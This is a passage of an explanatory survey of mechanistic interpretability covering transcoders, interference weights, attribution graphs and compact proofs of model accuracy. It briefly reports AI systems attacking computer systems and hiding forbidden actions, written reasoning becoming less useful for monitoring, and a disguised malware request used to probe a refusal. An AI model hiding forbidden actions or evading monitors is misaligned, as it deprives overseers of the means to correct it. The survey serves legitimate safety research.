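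The residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. It has to carry information between all the layers, and in GPT-2 small it has only one dimension for every 48 neurons. A neuron's value exists only within its own layer.

Overlap also creates interference, and Linsefors argues that widespread overlap would produce too much noise. A model could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but she thinks the lost capacity would probably outweigh the benefit. She adds that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If a layer computed many more functions than it had neurons, the method should find more active components than neurons, unless it misses rare ones.

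Toy models give this view some support. Bhagat and colleagues traced one apparent case of shared neurons to an unintended feature of the model's design, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim produced a real case only by using an unusual loss function.

The "social security" neurons are the clearest evidence against Linsefors's claim in a real language model. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as their idealised model of neuron sharing predicts. Her claim may therefore fit later layers better than early ones. It may also fit newer models better than Pythia, which doesn't use gated neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let models hold more features while keeping few neurons active, and a mixture of experts directly limits the number of active neurons.

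Models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, which could be explained either by superposition in the neurons or by combinations of readable neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players, whom a model could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A thousand neurons of this kind have about 166 million possible combinations of three. Under either explanation, probing would show that no single neuron identifies the group but three together do, though in this example each of the three neurons also makes sense alone.

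Even if Linsefors is right, the overlap still makes circuits harder to trace. Neurons in different layers are connected through the residual stream, so multiplying the matrices between them gives some connections that exist only because their directions overlap. A connection could therefore do nothing useful even if the neurons at both ends had clear meanings.

### What readable neurons would change

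In full models, the activation function stops path expansion at the neurons, and unreadable neurons keep it from starting again there. The 2026 results make the problem of unreadable neurons look considerably smaller, at least for strong activations in recent models on ordinary text. They don't affect the problem of the activation function, because even a perfectly readable neuron still mixes its inputs.

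A neuron's effect on later layers can also vary unexpectedly with how strongly it activates. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. These vectors came from a deliberate search, so typical neurons may be more predictable. But the example shows that knowing what two vectors do separately is not enough to predict what they do together.

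The number of neurons is also a problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 72 million, so describing each in ten words would take 720 million words, not counting descriptions of the connections between them. A particular answer involves far fewer, but the researchers still found 257 for the question about Dallas, which they reduced to 23 by hand. Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they propose grouping them into clusters and describing each cluster automatically.

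## Expanding paths through learned features instead of neurons

A transcoder is a network trained to imitate one MLP layer of a trained language model. It takes the same residual stream vector as input and predicts the layer's output. It has many more hidden units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at any token. If each unit represents a single feature, path expansion can trace paths to and from labelled features, even where the layer's neurons are hard to interpret.

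### How a transcoder reconnects the paths

For one layer, a transcoder computes

a = σ(W_enc x)

MLP(x) = W_dec a + e

where x is the vector in the residual stream, a lists the features' activations, and e is whatever the transcoder fails to predict. The function σ outputs zero unless a feature's input exceeds a threshold. The original model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only W_enc, W_dec and the thresholds. It minimises the size of e plus a penalty on active features. Without the penalty, the hidden units could be as tangled as the neurons.

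The first formula has the same shape as an MLP layer, so a feature still mixes the paths that feed it, as the "very good" neuron did. Features improve on neurons because both ends of each connection should now have a meaning.

In a deeper model, the direct effect of feature i on the input to a later feature j is

aᵢ × (encⱼ · decᵢ)

where decᵢ is the vector that feature i writes and encⱼ is the vector that feature j reads with. Only the first factor depends on the text. The second is a virtual weight, which a researcher can compute once from the matrices, as with the token-to-token tables of an attention-only model. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this split between input-dependent and input-invariant terms and tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, an earlier tool that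 finds features in a layer's activations but does not model how the layer computes them.

### Why correct features still have noisy connections

Even if a transcoder learned exactly the right features, their directions would overlap in the residual stream, as those of interpretable neurons do. Nearly every feature would therefore have a nonzero virtual weight to nearly every later feature, including unrelated ones.

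*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies this problem with the network that stored five features as a pentagon. It treats the network as a tiny circuit meant to connect each feature to itself. The ideal table of connections would have a 1 for each feature's link to itself and 0 elsewhere. The actual table, WᵀW, also contains the overlaps between features.

The main example represents 100 features, each active 2% of the time, in 20 dimensions. Of the table's 10,000 entries, 9,900 should be zero, but they can't all be zero because the table passes through only 20 dimensions. If every feature's direction has length 1, the squares of the unwanted entries must add up to at least 100²/20 − 100 = 400. Their typical size is then at least 0.2, compared with 1 for the 100 entries that should be nonzero.

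Olah and colleagues give two main definitions of interference:

- **Difference from an ideal weight.** Interference is the gap between the observed weight and the one a larger model would have if it didn't need to compress its features.
- **Effect on the loss.** A weight is interference if removing it improves the model's predictions or makes no difference to them.

The two definitions can give different results. If a useful connection has a weight of 0.8 and the ideal is 1, −0.2 is interference under the first definition, while the whole weight is real under the second. The first also works best if the compressed weights are sums of the ideal ones, which they may not be. For example, two features that share one dimension with opposite signs, and that both need doubling, can use the same weight of 2 rather than the sum of two weights.

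In the 100-feature model, the real weights are mostly larger than the noise. Their sizes overlap more in real language models. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, for example, a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) had real and unwanted weights of similar sizes. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap by putting 128 features into 16 dimensions and giving them a random pattern of connections to implement. When the sizes overlap, deleting small weights would remove some real connections and keep some of the noise.

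Training the 100-feature model twice from different random starts also helped distinguish real weights from interference weights. The real weights were positive in both runs, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. However, longer training made the interference more structured, and training a large language model twice just to filter out interference would be impractical.

### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

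In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 1,024 ReLU neurons, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no layer normalization and no biases, so every path between nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices.

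They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the MLP layer and multiplied out all the connections. Each of the 1,024 positions in the text counts as an input alongside the 4,096 tokens, for 5,120 inputs in total. The weights fall into six families:

| Family | What each weight connects | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | An input directly to a possible next token | 21 million |
| Tokens to features | An input directly to a feature | 21 million |
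| Features to logits | A feature to a possible next token | 17 million |
| Tokens to logits through OV | An input that a head attends to, and a possible next token | 84 million |
| Tokens to features through OV | An input that a head attends to, and a feature | 84 million |
| QK | Two inputs, setting how much a head attends from one to the other | 105 million |

The first, fourth and sixth families are the tables that Elhage and colleagues read in 2021. The transcoder adds the other three. The six families together turn 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, because each pair of endpoints gets its own weight instead of sharing the residual stream.

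Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts that "E" comes next. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

The last token before the prediction is "IN". Its largest direct virtual weight is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Training produced this weight only because the token vectors share 256 dimensions. The weight connects two known tokens, so a badly learned feature cannot explain it.

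### Measuring whether a weight matters and whether it helps

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities change when a weight is removed. For a weight w that leads to a logit, it is

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation at the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives the target token. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. A positive value means that the weight improves predictions.

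A large weight can easily have little effect. For illustration, take two weights from the same token and consider only the places where that token occurs, so that s is 1:

| Weight | Probability of the target | How often the target comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | Never | 0.00045 | −0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% of the time | 0.08 | 0.065 |

The first weight is three times as large but less than a hundredth as effective. Other paths have made its target so unlikely that adding 3 to the logit barely matters. Both measures are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss.

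The "utions" weight follows this pattern. It is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the next few were also plausible continuations in capitals.

A feature's largest weights are sometimes helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the East Asian full stop and to byte sequences that begin Chinese characters. Sorting weights by effectiveness doesn't always separate the helpful ones from the harmful ones. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages has large, harmful weights to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those down the list, but other harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

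A feature that fires on newlines in lists of code declarations is harder to read from its weights. Its largest positive direct inputs come from position in the text, but position has little net effect because it also reaches the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. The direct weight from the newline token is small. The feature relies on attention to detect that the text is code, which pushes it toward firing at newlines and other whitespace alike. Strong negative direct weights then keep it from firing at the other whitespace tokens. Those negative weights are among the most effective, so the researchers could find the right explanation from the ranking, but they still had to work out how the paths fitted together.

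To see how common each kind of weight is, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the range of effectiveness and measured their helpfulness over a billion tokens. The least effective weights did almost nothing. Those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training had apparently got the model's most important connections right but left many of the minor ones wrong.

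### How many weights are left after pruning

If most virtual weights are noise, deleting them might leave a program short enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

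A rise of 0.01 nats increases perplexity by about 1%, and 0.07 by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. But even after the 85% cut, the explanation has 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Keeping only roughly 1% of the weights, which brings their number down to about the original's parameter count, badly damaged the predictions.

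A better ranking might allow more weights to be removed, so the team also estimated how many weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. About 40% were negative and most values were close to zero, which makes the 47.6% weaker evidence that these weights help. Counting only weights with a statistically significant benefit still leaves tens of percent, or tens of millions of weights. Some of these have tiny effects, because even a negligible benefit can be statistically significant when measured over a billion tokens.

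The team estimates that 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit, and that 13.6%, or about 45 million, provide 99%. Even 8 million weights is nearly three times the size of the original model. That might be acceptable if each weight were easy to understand, but it is a lot to read for a one-layer model. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing millions together could do more damage.

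Turner and colleagues doubt that another way of scoring the weights would do much better. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. For example, a model might follow the rule that word-ending tokens lead to tokens that begin new words. This rule would need only one weight between two suitable categories, but it takes an enormous number of weights between individual tokens. They do not yet have a method for finding such categories.

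The experiment has several limitations. The transcoder has some polysemantic features, and the four heads are probably polysemantic too. The transcoder's error is added back into the logits without being scored, so the ranking omits whatever part of the MLP layer's computation that error contains. For QK weights, the effectiveness formula treats repeated uses of a token as independent and ignores some interactions between features. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and a fully trained model might have a different mix of useful weights and noise.

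The methods also require too much computation in large models. Measuring helpfulness for every weight was impractical even here. A transcoder with 30 million features, the size Anthropic has used for a production model, has about 450 trillion pairs of features. Scores based on which features are active together take less computation, but they tend to miss inhibition, because when one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together.

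### Tracing one prompt at a time

Anthropic's researchers had already found a way to avoid most of these weights. Interference mainly clutters a table that has to cover every possible text. On a particular prompt, nearly all features are inactive, and an inactive feature sends nothing along its connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore traces how a model arrives at one output on one prompt. The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on another. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was the main motivation for the method.

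The graphs use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Models often repeat a feature over many layers, and a single cross-layer feature can represent all of the repeats. Using these features reduced the average path length between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The largest of these transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. The team estimated that training a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

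The transcoders are far from exact. For the 18-layer model, about 88 features were active per token and the reconstruction error was 11.5%. For Haiku, 235 features were active per token and the error was 21.7%. When the team replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the transcoder, its top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. Easy predictions did not inflate this score, because the team had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. However, errors in early layers could grow through the many later layers.

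For the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues avoid this drift by copying three things from the original model's run on the prompt:

1. The attention patterns.
2. The divisors used in layer normalization.
3. The transcoder's error at each layer and position, which they add back as a separate node.

The rewritten model now gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, as with other frozen maps. But a transcoder graph keeps more of the computation than a map that also freezes the neurons, because each feature's threshold still operates. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

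For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote its first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Other features detect that the text is partway through an acronym. Suppressing the features for one of the words also weakened the features further along that word's path, as the graph predicted.

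The full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Removing the less important nodes typically makes a graph ten times smaller but reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand and present a simplified diagram.

### What the graphs miss

When attention is frozen, the graph no longer explains why the model attends where it does. Consider the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and its graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". The graph does not show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came just before it. The 2021 analysis of two-layer models explained this step through K-composition, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graph is a regression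 in this respect.

The same gap appears in multiple-choice questions. When asked when World War II ended, the model answers "B", and the graph traces this answer to the "B" next to the correct option. But the model picks out 1945 as the right year through its attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain. The team found features that seem to mark correct answers, but could only guess how attention used them.

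Error nodes cause other failures, because they feed into later features but have no inputs of their own. In one test, the team asked Haiku to write malware in a request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team could not trace where the refusal began. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. Explanations would be especially useful for such unusual prompts.

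A graph normally leaves out inactive features too, although their inactivity can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are suppressed when a question names a familiar person. To explain why Haiku answered, a researcher needs to know that those features were off and what turned them off. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

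*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the graphs in case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a summary in Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research notes, the graphs gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even they describe only part of what the model did.

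### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP layer's output perfectly on ordinary text and still compute it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input. The layer uses two ReLU neurons per input, and a transcoder trained on random inputs finds the same solution.

Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear about 5% of the time. The layer the transcoder was imitating stayed the same and had no special response to this input. But the transcoder learned a new feature that recognized the repeated input and produced its whole output at once. The three features that should have handled it changed so that they no longer fired on it.

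The penalty on active features causes this. The original method needs three features for the repeated input, while the memorized answer needs only one. Both give the right output, so their prediction error is the same, but the penalty is lower for the memorized answer, so training favors it even though it differs from the original method.

The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorizing feature adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three outputs. For inputs of 1, 1 and 1, it correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If the first input rises to 1.1, the correct outputs are 1.1, 1 and 1, but this feature gives 1.1 for all three. A researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorized an example and that its three inputs affected one another.

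A possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the layer's outputs and how they change with its inputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorizing feature, though some other features remained slightly off. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model. When features share neurons, a small change to the input also produces side effects through those neurons, and a transcoder that copied them would be modelling the interference.

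A single-layer transcoder's mechanism can differ from the model's only within that layer, because the next transcoder starts from the real residual stream. A cross-layer transcoder's mechanism can also differ across layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests these transcoders on a toy model of logical operations whose circuits are known. They could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case in a language model. With separate transcoders for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over several layers, but the cross-layer version showed only early Copenhagen features. Its shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but they may leave out steps that the model takes.

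For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the original and rewritten models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be identical. The differences grew considerably over later layers, even with larger transcoders, so a graph is more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

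### The move away from full decomposition

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues still described the long-term goal as a set of readable units joined by connections that hold for every input. On December 3, 2026, the same Anthropic team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had changed its priorities. It had historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year it had moved toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing models at other levels of detail.

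Lindsey gives several reasons. Safety work already needs interpretability, both to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use and to predict how training will affect later models. Monitoring models by reading what they write is also becoming harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without spelling out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that inspect a model's internal activations are therefore more urgent. And after AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, Anthropic needs to find out what caused such behaviour and explain it publicly.

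These reasons concern what is useful now, not whether full decomposition is possible. To learn whether a model believed it was in a simulation, an investigator may need only one feature or direction, rather than a complete account of the network. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

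## Proving what a model does by checking cases

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. If a model has few enough possible inputs, researchers can run it on all of them and establish exactly what it does on each. This requires no understanding of the network, but the number of possible inputs grows very quickly with input length and vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 64 allows 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs of four tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows roughly 10^94 inputs of twenty tokens, about the length of one sentence.

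The alternative is to sort the inputs into groups and prove a limit on how badly the model can do in each. Someone who knows how the model works can choose groups in which checking a few worst cases covers all the rest. Gross and colleagues tried this on their Max-of-K models, which return the largest of K numbers.

### A model that finds the largest of four numbers

The main models, which have one attention head and no MLP layer, take four numbers from 0 to 63 and give their answer at the last position. The team trained 151 models from different random starts, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, they were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

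The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. In the QK table, raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, whatever the last number is, so after the softmax each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. In the OV table, attending to a number favours that number as the answer, except for numbers below about 7. These exceptions hardly matter, because the largest of four random numbers is almost never that small. Position and the direct path have little effect.

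Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of running that calculation on a particular model. The theorem is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

### One shortened proof, step by step

The simplest shortcut uses the split into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path, but little knowledge of what the circuits do. It works as follows:

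1. Group the inputs by their largest number, their last number, and how many of the first three numbers are smaller than the largest. In one group, the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and two of the first three are smaller than 50. This group has 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500 inputs.
2. Consider only the inputs in which the two smaller numbers are equal, such as 50, 31, 31, 20. There are 50 choices for the repeated number.
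3. For each choice, assume the most harmful order of the first three numbers and the most harmful effect of position. The choice passes if 50 still beats every other answer.
4. Suppose that every choice passes except 48 and 49. The model must then also be right whenever the two smaller numbers are different passing numbers, such as 31 and 12. This makes 3 × 48 × 48 = 6,912 inputs correct. Count the other 588 as wrong, even though the model may get most of them right.
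5. Add up the correct inputs over all groups and divide by 16,777,216.

The fourth step works because attention takes a weighted average. Let w_x be the weight that the softmax gives to the number x before dividing by the total, and let v_x be how much attending to x favours some wrong answer over the right one. The other two numbers, 50 and 20, add fixed amounts N to the top of the fraction and W to the bottom. Leaving out position, the head's support for the wrong answer is:

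both smaller numbers are x: (2w_x v_x + N) / (2w_x + W)

both are y: (2w_y v_y + N) / (2w_y + W)

one of each: (w_x v_x + w_y v_y + N) / (w_x + w_y + W)

Adding the numerators and the denominators of the first two fractions gives twice the numerator and denominator of the third. A fraction formed this way always lies between the original two, so a mixed input cannot be worse than both of the unmixed ones.

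This reduces 16.8 million inputs to about 179,000 cases. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 95.3% over the 151 models.

The method also works for longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The case-by-case proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### What the shorter proofs give up

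To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to avoid checking every combination of largest number, last number and one other, which required knowing how the head works. In the model they examined most closely, attending fully to a smaller number could typically shift the logits towards a wrong answer by about 43. But a number just below the largest gets only about a third as much attention as the largest, which reduces the shift to about 13. For a number four below the largest, the shift is about 0.3. Attending to the largest number typically gives the right answer a logit lead of at least 7.

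The exact value of a small number therefore hardly matters. The shorter proof assumes the worst case for all numbers far enough below the largest. It counts inputs with closer numbers as wrong, and these alone make up about 6.9% of all inputs.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each largest, last and other number | 34 million | 95.3% |
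| Assume the worst for all sufficiently small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| As in the third row, with a cheaper bound on the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The operation counts are rounded to powers of two. The last proof saves few operations at this size because the OV table still has to be multiplied out, and the team found no good way to shorten that part. Its advantage would grow with model size.

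The fourth row shows how easily a proof can lose accuracy. Suppose one part of the model adds 5 to the right answer's lead for one token and subtracts 5 for another, while a second part does the reverse, so the total is always zero. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −10, which could only happen if the same position held two different tokens. Moving the shared variation into one of the two parts before taking worst cases avoids most of this loss. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

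AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, presents such proofs as a way to check whether interpretability work has succeeded. A good explanation should allow a short proof with a strong guarantee. The Max-of-K results partly support this. Several of the proofs treat the QK table as a single pattern in which larger numbers score higher. Models whose tables were closer to that pattern tended to have stronger guarantees, but closeness accounted for only 41% of the variation even in the clearest case. A weak guarantee can also come from a crude proof of a good explanation, as the fourth row shows.

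### How small errors add up

Any explanation of a trained network leaves something out. An ablation test replaces the unexplained part with typical values, whereas a proof has to assume the worst possible values. The difference between the two grows with the number of components.

Suppose the right answer leads by 2 logits, and the explanation of each component could be off by 0.1 in either direction. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel. A proof cannot assume this, and if the components come one after another, it may also have to allow for each one enlarging the errors it receives, here by 10%:

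| Components | Typical total if errors are independent | Worst case | Worst case if each component also enlarges earlier errors by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10 | about 13,800 |

With 100 components, the answer would normally be safe, but neither worst-case bound can prove it.

The same thing happened in the Max-of-K model, within a single attention head. The head's QK table is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and asked how much what remained could change the comparison between two numbers. On their scale, raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7.

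| How they bounded the leftover | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and look at every entry | 1.85 |
| Multiply them out, then use the most that the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The last figure is useless because the scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440. A method designed for this problem reduced the bound to 5.67 but still used some of the matrix multiplication that the shortest proofs need to avoid.

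The leftover matrices look like random noise. The team suspects that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up across a network, and without that explanation a proof can't rely on the errors canceling. Even an attention-only model would have this problem if it had many layers.

### Why an MLP layer breaks the grouping

An MLP layer also undermines the grouping. In the Max-of-K proof, the result for a mixed input lies between the results for the unmixed inputs, but two ReLU neurons are enough to break this rule.

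Suppose token A adds 1 to a quantity s and token B subtracts 1. The two neurons compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), which add up to the absolute value of s. The model answers correctly if the result is at least 1.

| Input | s | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| B, B | −2 | 2 | Yes |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | No |

The mixed input fails even though both unmixed inputs pass. A proof can handle this by treating s above zero and s below zero as separate cases. But each case is a pattern of which neurons are on and which are off, and every added neuron can double the number of patterns.

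The other option is to not split the cases and use only the range of each neuron's output. If s can be anywhere from −2 to 2, each neuron outputs something between 0 and 2, so this method can only bound the sum between 0 and 4. The true maximum is 2, because the two neurons are never on together. Ignoring that relationship adds another error to the total.

### An MLP layer that computes an integral

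Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, did find a way to check what an MLP layer computes without running every input. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that adds two numbers modulo 59. Its attention weights are fixed, so the MLP layer is the only important nonlinear part. Earlier researchers had worked out what such a layer computes, but confirmed it by running all the inputs.

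The model represents numbers as angles on a circle, using a few frequencies. Three regularities in the weights made a shorter account possible:

- Nearly all of a neuron's input, and of its effect on the output, comes from a single frequency.
- Each neuron has a phase φ, an angle by which its input is shifted. The shift in its output is almost exactly 2φ.
- For each frequency, the neurons' phases cover the whole circle.

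For a frequency k, each neuron therefore adds roughly this amount to the logit of answer c, apart from a scaling factor:

ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ)

The neurons differ mainly in φ. Adding them up is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, where each neuron is a rectangle whose height is the expression above and whose width comes from its weights. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over all values of φ, which equals

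⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the correct answer. One formula thus replaces a separate on-off case for each neuron at that frequency.

The formula also gives a quick error bound. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear half, which they could handle exactly, and an absolute value. The curve for the absolute-value half never has a slope steeper than 2, so a rectangle's error depends only on its width and on where φ falls within it. A single pass through the neurons bounds the error for all values of a, b and c.

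The actual error was 3% to 5%, while the proven bounds were 48% to 70%. The bounds are loose because the proof cannot account for gaps between rectangles cancelling neighboring overlaps. They also apply only to the layer's main computation and do not prove that the model adds correctly. For some pairs of a and b, the main signal nearly vanishes, and weaker signals at twice each frequency compensate.

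In 100 of 151 models trained from different random starts, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. In those 100 models, the integral was a close approximation for 82% of the frequencies.

The proof depends on hundreds of neurons computing shifted copies of one function whose integral has a known formula. A neuron for French text and one for Go code are not obviously shifted copies of the same function. Yip and colleagues think some of their steps could help with layers that have no exact formula, but they describe compressing MLP layers in general as an open problem.

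### Guarantees for models trained on text

By 2026, researchers were proving statements about text-trained models, but the proofs covered only small parts of the models or small sets of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved bounds, mostly for GPT-2, on how far transcoders and sparse autoencoders can differ from the layers they replace. For each test sentence, they collected the activations produced by swapping words for synonyms, then bounded the difference over every point in the region spanned by those activations.

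The bounds got worse in later layers. Loose proofs explain at most part of this, since a direct search for bad points also found larger errors there. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced its bound by about 90%. But of the 20 strongest features on a sentence, only two or three were certain to stay among the strongest throughout the region. This may be partly due to the model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

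Each of these guarantees covers one layer. To combine them, Ladner and Althoff would need every possible output of one layer to fall within the region they had checked for the next. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, the region they could check was about five times too small.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly extend findings about attention from a single input to a bounded region around it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check small circuits against simple reference programs on every input in a declared set, and explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models. None of the three provides a guarantee for a text-trained model that covers the whole model on every possible input, as the Max-of-K guarantee does.

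### Sampling instead of proof

One practical objection to such proofs is that measuring accuracy on a random sample of inputs is easier and usually more precise. For the task of finding the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimated an average accuracy of 99.5% by sampling, while their best proof guaranteed 88.4%. Sampling works equally well for a model with MLP layers.

Testing a model on a random sample of inputs reveals little about failures too rare to appear in the sample. If a model makes no mistakes on a million random inputs, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million. If each input is 20 tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the model could still fail on up to about 3 × 10^88 inputs, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

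The estimate also applies only to the kind of input sampled. A model tested on ordinary documents could behave differently on text written to mislead it. The Max-of-K proof has a separate result for each group of inputs, and these can be combined into a guarantee for any mix of the groups. Its 95.3% guarantee allows many more failures than sampling suggests, but the proof also identifies groups in which the model cannot fail except through rounding errors, which the proof does not account for.

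A third approach is to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights without requiring a proof. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the Max-of-K study, conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate something about a network, a method that uses the network's internal structure can do at least as well. Such a method could treat unexplained errors as random instead of assuming the worst, which would avoid the build-up seen in the proofs. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

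These estimates might not help anyone understand the model. According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation the method uses could be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

The clearest progress so far has been on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling for wide MLPs of this kind. The paper lists trained MLPs as a key challenge and suggests that finding the relevant structure in them will probably require knowing how the weights changed during training.

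## Narrow tasks with an answer known in advance

Yip and colleagues could replace hundreds of neurons with one integral because earlier researchers had already worked out how such networks do modular addition. Nanda and colleagues made the main discovery using a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

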